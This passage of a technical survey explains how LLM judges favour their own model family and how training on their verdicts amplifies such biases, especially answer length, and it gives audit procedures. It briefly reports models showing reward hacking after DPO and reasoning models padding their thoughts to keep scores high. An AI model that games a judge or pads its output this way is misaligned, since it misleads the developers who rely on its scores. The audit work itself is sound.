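Awuni and colleagues also measured how easily each judge could predict the answers it read. On average, a judge gave each token in a relative's answer about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. Adding this difference to their regression reduced the family effect by 61%. They warn that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the bias, because some other property could make a judge both predict an answer more easily and favour it. Still, when a judge's probabilities are available, an auditor can use them to spot unrelated models whose answers the judge predicts unusually well, since it may favour those models too.

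Goel and colleagues measure similarity by how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The similarity of two models is how far their agreement exceeds what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, divided by the largest possible excess. If two models agree 70% of the time and independent models would agree 50% of the time, their similarity is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, including models from other families. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

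The judges in this experiment had no reference answers, so shared mistakes are a simple explanation for the result, as they are for much of the measured self-preference. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so using a judge from a different developer is only a weak guarantee of independence.

### Running the test on a judge

An auditor can test for family favouritism with a second judge:

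1. List the models that wrote the training data and, as far as records allow, the models that those models learned from. Mark any that are related to the judge.
2. Choose a comparison judge from an unrelated family that agrees with people about as often as the current judge.
3. Have both judges score the same answers from a related model and an unrelated one, without model names.
4. For each judge, subtract the unrelated model's average score from the related model's. Then subtract the comparison judge's gap from the current judge's gap.
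5. Have people grade a sample of the answers to find out which judge's gap is closer to theirs.

Suppose the current judge gives the related model 5.8 and the unrelated model 5.0, while the comparison judge gives them 5.3 and 5.1. The gaps are 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimated favouritism is 0.6 points. The subtraction removes differences in the judges' general strictness but not in how much of the scale they use, so the auditor should first rescale the scores if one judge spreads them much more widely.

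### Results with newer judges

Most of the judges above date from 2024, and tests of newer ones disagree. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score customer-service conversations and found a same-family preference of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Both judges still ranked the 25 agents similarly (correlation 0.92), so a bias of this size matters mainly when candidates are close. In *Re-Search* (2026), three open-weight judges each rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. But the Qwen judge still ranked its own family last, which shows that a judge can inflate a related model's score without changing its rank.

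Pombal and colleagues found a much larger relative effect on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass incorrect code from its relative GPT-oss-120B as from unrelated models. The ratio was 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and close to 1 for most judges on the formatting instructions in IFEval. As with self-preference, GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely passes incorrect code from unrelated models.

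Other studies found little or no favouritism. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, GPT-5.4 scored its relative GPT-5.5 at 52.6%, while judges from two other model families scored it at 51.2% and 55.2%. GPT-5.4 also agreed with human annotators 97.1% of the time. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models higher when acting as a judge, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did so by similar margins. This suggests that the Claude models gave better answers, unless all three judges share the same bias.

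*AURA-Eval* (2026) tested a panel of three judges that label agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the judge from the tested model's own developer, the share of safe labels fell by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and none of the four changes was statistically significant. Only one of the three judges changed, however, so a related judge working alone could have a larger effect.

A panel drawn from several model families reduces the effect of each judge's favouritism, but by less than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families cut GPT-5's self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.2 to 4.2. They attribute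 part of the remaining self-preference to judges passing the same faulty code. A developer who adds a judge to a panel should check how often its mistakes coincide with those of the existing judges.

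## Calculating how a judge's bias changes the trained model

An auditor who has measured a judge's bias can estimate how much it would change a model trained on the judge's verdicts. The estimate depends on the size of the bias, the strength of the KL penalty and how often the model's outputs have the favoured feature before training.

### A bonus in the score

Suppose a judge's score for an answer y to a prompt x is

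$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)$$

Here q is the score the answer deserves for its quality, f is 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the bonus the judge gives for that feature. The feature might be exceeding a certain length or resembling the judge's own writing. For a pointwise judge, a padding test estimates b as the average difference in score between the long and short versions of each answer.

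Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty raises this score while holding the trained model near π_ref, the model it started from. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances the two aims:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. The formula follows because the training objective equals −β D_KL(π‖π*) plus a term that doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

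Now take two equally good answers, one long and one short. Dividing one probability by the other removes both the rescaling and q:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{b}{\beta}\right)$$

If long and short answers are equally good on the whole, the same factor applies to the model's overall odds of writing a long answer. With b = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. If the model wrote long answers half the time before training, its odds of writing one rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1 at the optimum, so 88% of its answers are long.

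A bonus can also outweigh a real difference in quality. If the short answer deserves 0.05 points more than the long one, the long answer still scores 0.05 higher after the bonus. The factor is then exp(1), and a model that was equally likely to write either answer before training will write the worse one 73% of the time afterward.

Only the ratio of b to β matters. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. For example, a judge might add half a point for length on a 10-point scale, with β = 0.05. If the developer trains on the raw scores, the factor is exp(10), and almost every answer becomes long. If the developer first divides the scores by ten, the factor is exp(1), and the share of long answers is 73%. The auditor therefore needs to know b in the units used in training.

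If a model's answer lengths roughly follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the judge adds b points per token, training to the optimum raises the average length by b·s²/β tokens. A bonus of 0.1 points per 100 tokens, with β = 0.05 and s = 100, adds 200 tokens. With s = 50 it adds only 50, because the model produces fewer long answers for training to favour.

The KL divergence that developers track during training may not reveal such a shift. If nothing else about the answers changes, moving a yes-or-no feature from 50% to 88% of answers adds only 0.33 to the divergence, and moving it from 50% to 100% adds 0.69.

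### Starting again from the new model

Developers often train in rounds, using the model from one round as π_ref in the next. Each round with the same judge multiplies the odds by the same factor. After t rounds the total factor is exp(tb/β), the same as from training once with β divided by t. The table again uses b = 0.1 and β = 0.05.

| Share before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
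|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |

A feature that is rare at first can look harmless after one round but dominate in later rounds. If the developer instead keeps the original model as π_ref, further rounds with the same judge don't change the optimum, and the first row stays at 88%. An audit should therefore record which model served as π_ref in each round.

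### From preference labels to the DPO optimum

A pairwise judge gives no score, but its choices imply one. Reward models and DPO usually assume that the probability of choosing one answer over another is σ(Δr), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, then

$$\sigma(\Delta r) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta r = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

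DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as a reward, which *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) calls the implicit reward. If length is all that distinguishes the answers, DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of the long and short answers differ by 0.405. The odds of a long answer have then grown by a factor of exp(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a model that began by writing long answers 50% of the time would write them 98% of the time.

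At β = 1 the factor would be 1.5, and the model would write long answers 60% of the time, which is how often the judge prefers them. Any smaller β raises the share of long answers above 60%. An auditor who compares the new model's answers with the old model's will see a smaller change, because half the old answers were already long. If 98% of the new answers are long and ties are split evenly, the new answer counts as the longer one in 74% of comparisons. This is still more than 60%, so training has amplified the bias.

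The calculation depends on how consistently the judge prefers longer answers. A judge that always picks the longer of two equal answers implies an infinite reward gap, and no value of β stops the optimal model from giving the longer answer 100% of the time. Soft labels avoid this problem. For example, when Bai and colleagues limited their judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, they also limited the reward gap implied by any one label to 0.405.

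### Why real training misses the optimum

These formulas assume that training runs until the model stops changing and that the model can represent any distribution of answers. Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps and use a limited set of answers. In reinforcement learning, a feature also spreads more slowly as it becomes common, because the model learns from differences between the answers it samples. For a yes-or-no feature, the reward's effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that have the feature, so the effect is about 13 times weaker at 98% than at 50%.

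An auditor can measure how much of the predicted shift occurred by comparing log-odds. If the share of long answers rose from 50% to 70%, their log-odds rose by 0.85. The predicted rise in the DPO example is 4.05, so training produced about a fifth of it.

The calculated share isn't an upper limit, though. Park and colleagues used DPO to train models on two sets of human preferences in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In one set, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long. The implicit reward was almost unrelated to length on the answers in the data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the models' own answers, which were longer than most in the data. The models had learned a preference for length that appeared only outside the range of their training data,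 so a calculation based on the labels can't predict it.

### Selecting the best of several answers

Filtering has no β, but it can shift a model just as far. Suppose a developer samples four answers to each prompt and fine-tunes on the one with the highest score. A judge that scores in whole numbers produces many ties. If all four answers tie and the judge or the script picks the longest, the selected answer is short only when all four are short. If half of the model's answers are long, that happens 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time, so 94% of the selected answers are long. If only two answers tie for first place, 75% are long.

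A judge with a milder preference has a much smaller effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyses a selector that picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward. If such a selector prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, selecting one answer from two raises the share of long answers from 50% to 55%. Selecting one from four raises it to 58%, and selecting one from a very large number raises it to 60%.

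Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with very many candidates, t rounds of selection and retraining have the same result as one round of reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. It would therefore take ten rounds to reach 98%, the optimum of a single DPO run at β = 0.1. The same judge can do very different amounts of damage depending on how the developer uses its verdicts.

### Which biases GRPO cancels

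GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which determines whether an answer becomes more or less probable. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the advantage of answer i as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where both the mean and the standard deviation come from the group of answers to one prompt. Putting r = q + bf into the numerator gives

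$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \big(q_i - \text{mean}(q)\big) + b\,\big(f_i - \text{mean}(f)\big)$$

If every answer in the group has the feature, f_i equals its mean and the second term is zero. In the invented group below, a judge either adds one point to every answer because it is related to the trained model, or adds half a point to long answers only. The last three columns show how far each answer's score is from the group's mean.

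| Answer | Quality | No bias | One point for every answer | Half a point for long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 7.0 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| B, long | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| C, short | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D, long | 6.6 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The flat bonus changes nothing. The length bonus makes the best answer less probable and the worst one more probable. Random errors can also reverse an advantage, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that this risk keeps growing as a judge's inconsistency increases relative to the real differences within the group.

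Uniform self-preference therefore cancels out in GRPO when the trained model writes every answer, even if that model is also the judge. It also cancels out in reinforcement learning with a reward model because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimal policy π* unchanged. A bonus that grows with resemblance to the judge's writing doesn't cancel, because some answers in a group resemble that writing more than others.

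A flat bonus can still do harm if the scale has a ceiling. On a 10-point scale, adding two points to scores of 9, 8, 8 and 7 gives 10, 10, 10 and 9, so the judge no longer distinguishes the best answer from the next two. A flat bonus also lets weaker answers through if a developer keeps every answer above a fixed pass mark.

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem, because it can make a small bias affect the advantages as much as a large one. Suppose four answers are equally good, two are long, and the judge adds b points to each long one. The long answers score b/2 above the mean and the short ones b/2 below it. The standard deviation is also b/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether b is 0.001 or 1.

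Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's optimum therefore differs from the exponential formula. For two possible answers and very large groups, the optimum depends on which answer scores higher but not on the size of the difference. They use β = 0.04, the default at the time in a widely used Hugging Face training library. At that setting, a bonus of 0.01 for long answers would raise their share from 50% to 56% under the exponential formula, but to above 99.9% under GRPO if the answers are tied on quality.

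This extreme result requires a judge that scores consistently, and the shift is smaller if noise decides most comparisons. Suppose a judge scores the longer of two equally good answers higher 60% of the time. With groups of two and β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the longer answer 81% of the time, compared with 98% for DPO. Real differences in quality also weaken the effect, because they increase the standard deviation and so reduce the share of the advantage that comes from length. The effect is therefore largest on prompts where all the answers are about equally good.

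Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied the same scaling in models that recommend films, books and music. They rewarded titles that people on Reddit had suggested, and used no language-model judge. If the reward is the fraction of people who named a title, one person's vote out of 40 can produce the same advantage as a unanimous choice. They call this fortyfold magnification a worst case. Rewards of 0 or 1 kept the scaling within a factor of about 1.5 in groups of eight, and one model trained normally even on averaged rewards once they controlled the length of its lists. Averaging a panel of judges' scores also produces fractional rewards, so a single biased judge could have a disproportionate effect when the others agree.

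Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. According to Vojnovic and Yun, this restores the ordinary reward term, and changing the KL penalty calculation as well brings the optimum back close to the exponential formula.

### Preference data from several models

When the two answers in a pair come from different models, self-preference and family favouritism no longer cancel out, so they affect which model's answers the trained model learns to imitate.

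Suppose model R is related to the judge and model U is not. Their answers are equally good, but R uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and U in 30%. Bullet points don't affect the judge's choices, but the judge picks R's answer 60% of the time because R is related to it. Bullet points will then appear in 60% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well such a feature predicts the label:

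$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,p_f(\text{chosen}) - p_f(\text{rejected})\,\big|$$

Here p_f is the share of answers with the feature, and 0.5 means that the feature predicts nothing. In the example the result is only 0.55, but the judge chooses the answer with bullet points in 58% of the pairs where only one answer has them. If DPO could use no other difference between the answers, its optimum at β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers with bullet points from 50% to 96%. A judge with no opinion about bullet points would have had no such effect if the trained model had written both answers in every pair.

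Curci and colleagues tested an extreme case in which authorship alone determined the label. They took a data set of answers from many models, ranked by a judge, had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B answer the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. All six models they trained improved on average with the original data. With the Qwen3 pair's answers instead, three got worse and the other three improved much less or not at all. In a separate test, OLMo2-1B gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks with the original data and lost 0.1 with data from several such pairs.

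The larger model's answers were usually better, so most of the labels were right. Curci and colleagues attribute the failure to stylistic differences between the two models that wrote the answers. DPO can fit these differences without teaching the trained model what makes an answer good. The two data sets also contained different answers, so style may not account for the whole gap. But adding answers from more models recovered part of the lost performance for most of the trained models, even without a judge, which supports their explanation. All the trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

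Mixing answers from many authors works because no single style always wins. If R appears in only a fifth of the pairs, the accuracy in the example falls from 0.55 to 0.51. It reaches 0.5 only if the judge's choices are unrelated to style, which isn't true of a judge that favours its own model family. Better models may also share a style, and then the feature predicts the label even with a fair judge. *More is Less* (2025) reports a related problem in safety training, where models trained with DPO on answers from several models showed reward hacking. Matching the answers' lengths did not make those models significantly harder to attack.

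The auditor should calculate Acc_f separately for each type of task. If the chosen model uses headings in 90% of its maths answers and 10% of its letters, and the rejected model does the reverse, headings don't predict the label across the whole dataset. Within each task, they predict it 90% of the time, and the trained model can learn this pattern because it can tell a maths problem from a letter.

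### When bias feeds the next round

A loop arises when a trained model influences its own later training by writing the next set of answers, replacing π_ref or becoming the judge. Training a model on its own answers doesn't by itself make a bias grow. If half of the model's answers are long and the developer trains it on an unselected sample of them, about half should still be long afterwards.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then training each new version on the previous one's outputs. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In a variant with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale from the fourth cycle on.

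DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's answers as better and the original model's answers as worse. The traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest model and used it as π_ref, but they mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. This matches the calculation, in which the odds multiply only if π_ref changes between cycles. However, the labels always favoured the latest model, so the experiment shows the effect of a completely consistent preference, and a real judge's preference would be weaker.

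When the same judge selects the training data in every round, the model drifts systematically toward what that judge favours. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if a developer trains only on selected outputs, the expected value of exp(r), where r is the judge's score, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model eventually produces only the highest-scoring answers that it could write at the start. If two answers differ only in a feature the judge slightly favours, the one without it eventually disappears.

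Mixing in reference answers from a fixed source limits this. Suppose half of the reference answers are long, and the judge with a 60% preference selects the rest of the training data from many candidates. With no reference answers, the share of long answers approaches 100%. If reference answers make up 10% of the training data, the share settles at 87%, and if they make up half, it settles at 59%. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference data if the judge selects less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per selection.

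Their experiment with an image generator shows how an indirect preference can grow. They selected pictures that a classifier could identify confidently, regardless of what the pictures showed. Some of the ten categories were easier to identify, and the proportions became increasingly uneven over repeated rounds. When two-thirds of the training data came from real images, the categories stayed roughly balanced. The loop also depends on the selector's aims. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) analyses data selected to work against users' preferences and finds that retraining on it can leave a model vulnerable.

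A loop can also slow down because the judge's preference weakens. In the reward model that Zhao and colleagues studied, scores barely rose with length beyond about 100 tokens, so b would shrink as answers grew longer. Changing the judge can also help, because the log-odds after several rounds equal the starting log-odds plus the sum of b/β over the rounds. A second judge that penalises length as much as the first rewarded it would cancel the shift, while one with the same bias would continue it.

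The loop is harder to predict when the trained model becomes the judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which a model's reward for an answer is the log of the probability it gives that answer, and each round starts from the latest model. Putting this reward into the formula for π* raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β before rescaling. With two possible answers at 60% and 40% and β = 1, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. With a fixed judge that has a 60% preference for the first answer, the share would rise to 69%, 77% and 84%. If both answers had started at 50%, the self-judging model's probabilities would not have changed, so a small initial difference determines which answer the model comes to favour.

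Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, find similar behaviour when people's preferences gradually shift toward what a model already produces. When training uses only selected outputs, the process can end in many different states, each with one kind of output having displaced the rest. A kind that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's outputs and people's preferences will displace the others. With enough reference data, the process settles in the same state wherever it began. Much the same may happen when a developer replaces the judge with each newly trained model, though Wei, Xie and colleagues didn't study that case.

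A bias measured before training indicates which way later rounds will shift the model, as long as the judge stays fixed. If the judge changes along with the model, the auditor has to measure the bias again each round.

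## Checking the trained model for longer answers

The calculation predicts how far a judge's bias could shift a trained model. To measure the actual shift, an auditor compares the model's answers before and after training. Longer answers alone don't show that the model learned a bias, because the extra text may be useful and training can lengthen answers for other reasons.

### Running the check

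1. Choose several hundred prompts that training didn't use. Have the old and new versions of the model answer each one with the same sampling settings and a length limit that cuts off almost no answers.
2. Record the average length for each version and the share of prompts on which the new answer is longer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, count the reasoning and the answer separately.
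3. In the training data, count how often the label favoured the longer answer, and by how many tokens. For GRPO, check whether the longer answers in each group scored higher.
4. Compare old and new answers of about the same length. One way is to sample several answers per prompt from each version and keep pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%.
5. Have people judge these matched pairs and also the ordinary answers, without knowing which version wrote which.

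With 400 prompts, chance moves the share in step 2 by about 2.5 points in either direction, so a share of 60% is clear evidence that the answers have become longer. The table shows how to interpret the comparisons if they have.

| People's choice at matched length | People's choice between ordinary answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | No preference, or the old answer | The model learned to write more without improving |
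| No preference | The new answer | The extra text is useful, or people reward padding too |
| The new answer | The new answer | A real gain, perhaps with some needless length |

In the second case, an editor can cut restatements and general remarks from the new answers. If people like the shortened answers just as much, the cut text was padding.

Step 3 helps show whether the labels caused the growth. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on training with checkable answers, derives that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. The same reasoning should apply to a judge's scores. This can be checked by multiplying each answer's advantage by its length and adding the results. For example, four answers with advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1 and lengths of 300, 200, 200 and 100 tokens give a total of +200. A positive total across the first training batches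 is an early warning of growth.

The derivation doesn't cover the versions of GRPO described earlier, which divide an answer's credit or blame among its tokens and so encourage long wrong answers. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers averaged 281 tokens before GRPO and 295 after 100 steps, while correct answers stayed at 212. The test covered only 100 maths problems, so the increase could be due to chance.

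### Early studies with human preferences

The main studies of length growth date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama-7B models on a reward model's scores with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. It used three preference datasets, none labelled by a language-model judge. People compared the answers in WebGPT, and readers' upvotes ranked the answers in the Stack Exchange data. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers under instructions to make one better than the other, and the labels came from those instructions.

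| Data set | Labels favouring the longer answer | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward model's average score rose within each band. Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers are short and score 5.0, and 20 are long and score 6.0, for an average of 5.2. After training, 20 short answers score 5.1 and 80 long ones score 6.1, for an average of 5.9. The overall average rises by 0.7 points but the average within each band rises by only 0.1, so 14% of the gain isn't due to length. The Stack Exchange figure is high partly because the answers were already close to the length limit before training.

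Training amplified the bias on WebGPT. People had preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the lengths of answers from before and after training barely overlapped, so the new answer must have been longer on nearly every prompt. Much of the amplification happened in the reward model, whose scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The reward model learned little from most of the training pairs, and in the few it learned confidently, people had usually preferred the longer answer.

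Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, OpenAI models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. A high win rate from a judge therefore doesn't prove that the trained model learned anything from the reward model beyond length.

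The length reward also changed the answers in ways other than length. The longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, while answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers instead.

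To test whether the labels caused answers to grow longer, they removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack Exchange, answers fell to 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the judges preferred them to the normally trained model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured longer answers, and answers grew to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. PPO doesn't always lengthen answers. A reward model trained on human labels about harm mildly favoured short answers, and training on its scores did not lengthen answers.

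### Length growth under DPO

Park and colleagues also trained their DPO models only on human labels, and used GPT-4 to choose the winners in the final evaluation. The models' answers roughly doubled in length, although the chosen answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. Answers grew more at smaller values of β, as the calculation predicts.

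The doubling is strong evidence of amplification, but a small average gap in length can accompany a strong preference. If the two answers in every pair differ by four tokens and the longer one always wins, the average gap is only four tokens even though the preference is absolute. The auditor therefore needs to know how often longer answers win and how many tokens longer they are.

Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO's loss:

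$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Here y_w is the chosen answer, y_l the rejected one, |y| an answer's length in tokens, and r̂ DPO's implicit reward. The new term attributes part of each label to length, so the model doesn't have to learn that part. Suppose the labels favour the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the difference is 40 tokens. As calculated earlier, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. With α = 0.01, one of the values in the study, the length term is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, leaving the model almost no length preference to learn. A larger α would teach the model to write shorter answers, even when extra detail would be useful.

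The study also compared regularised models trained with β = 0.05 to ordinary DPO models trained with β = 0.5, whose answers were about as long on average. The regularised models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4's preference for longer answers can't easily explain the difference, but the study had no human raters to confirm the result.

On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The regularised model improved more slowly but finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. An auditor with access to intermediate versions of a model should therefore measure length early in training as well as at the end.

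### Models that judged their own answers

In the next two studies, models learned from their own judgments. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgments. A model had drafted the judgments, and the researchers kept those that agreed with human rankings. In each of the next two rounds, the latest model wrote four answers per prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair for DPO.

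The table shows average length and win rate on AlpacaEval, along with accuracy on GSM8K and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training so far | Average length | Win rate | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data and example judgments | 1,092 | 9.9% | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| One round of its own judgments | 1,552 | 15.4% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| Two rounds of its own judgments | 2,552 | 20.4% | 57.7% | 31.9% |

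Answers grew by 42% in the first round of self-judging and by 64% in the second. If the judge's preference for length caused this, it is amplification over rounds. Each round started from the latest model, and the calculation predicts that the odds multiply in that case. But the judge also changed, and the second round used 6,942 pairs instead of 3,964, so compounding may not explain all of the acceleration. An auditor would count how often the longer answer won in each round's pairs to compare the judge's preference with the growth.

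The model's answers grew longer after it was trained on its own judgments. But human rankings had helped teach it to judge, so its preference for length may have come partly from people.

The answers may also have improved. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the later models won by larger margins. The researchers didn't match the answers for length, though, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. Accuracy on GSM8K and Natural Questions fell slightly while the win rate doubled, so any improvement was probably in how the model presented its answers rather than in its maths or factual knowledge.

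*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method that controls length when choosing the training pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored its own answers, and in the first two rounds it also compared its own judgments to learn to judge better. It had learned to judge partly from human-ranked answers before the first round, but after that the preference labels came from its own judgments.

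The control treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good. If scores for a prompt range from 3.8 to 4.8, ρ = 0.1 puts answers scoring at least 4.7 in the top tier and answers scoring 3.9 or less in the bottom tier. The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. At ρ = 0, only the scores determine which answers are chosen and rejected.

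Over four rounds of training, average answer length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. This is good evidence that the gain didn't depend on length. However, GPT-4 chose the winners and may have rewarded other features of style.

The researchers also varied the control in the fourth round of a simpler version, in which the model didn't train on its judgments.

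| Fourth round | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| No control (ρ = 0) | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

Without the control, the model wrote longer answers and won more often, but its length-controlled win rate didn't improve. A learned length bias would produce this pattern, although differences of a point or two could be chance. At ρ = 0.3, the answers became shorter and the length-controlled win rate rose slightly, but the ordinary win rate fell, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would have chosen to train without the control.

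The right value of ρ also depends on the training method. With the full method, answers grew from 2,064 to 2,127 characters in the fourth round at ρ = 0.3, and became shorter only at ρ = 0.4.

### Results with newer models

Answers grew much less in a 2026 study that used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* trained two models on that reward model's scores for 1,000 steps with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. A second run for each model added a bonus for shorter answers, but only if their quality score had already given them a positive advantage, so the bonus couldn't make training encourage a bad answer.

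| Model and training | Tokens | Hard prompts | Creative writing | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 3,792 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 29.2 |
| Quality score only | 4,207 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 26.9 |
| With length bonus | 2,845 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before | 6,571 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
| Quality score only | 7,199 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 40.1 |
| With length bonus | 4,904 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.0 |

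Training on the quality score alone lengthened outputs by about 10%. Whether that counts as amplification depends on how strongly the reward model favoured length on these prompts. With the bonus, outputs were about 25% shorter than before training. The model still kept nearly all of the gains on hard prompts and creative writing, so those gains didn't require longer outputs.

It is less certain whether the answers were better. Scores rose sharply on hard prompts and creative writing, which GPT-4.1 graded, but fell on IFBench, which uses a program to check whether a model followed precise instructions. Most of that fall also occurred without the bonus, so the bonus was not its main cause.

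The token counts include the models' reasoning, so they don't show how much the visible answers changed. Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models that produce repetitive thoughts and needless self-corrections to keep their scores high. A check that measures only the length of the final answer would miss this extra reasoning.

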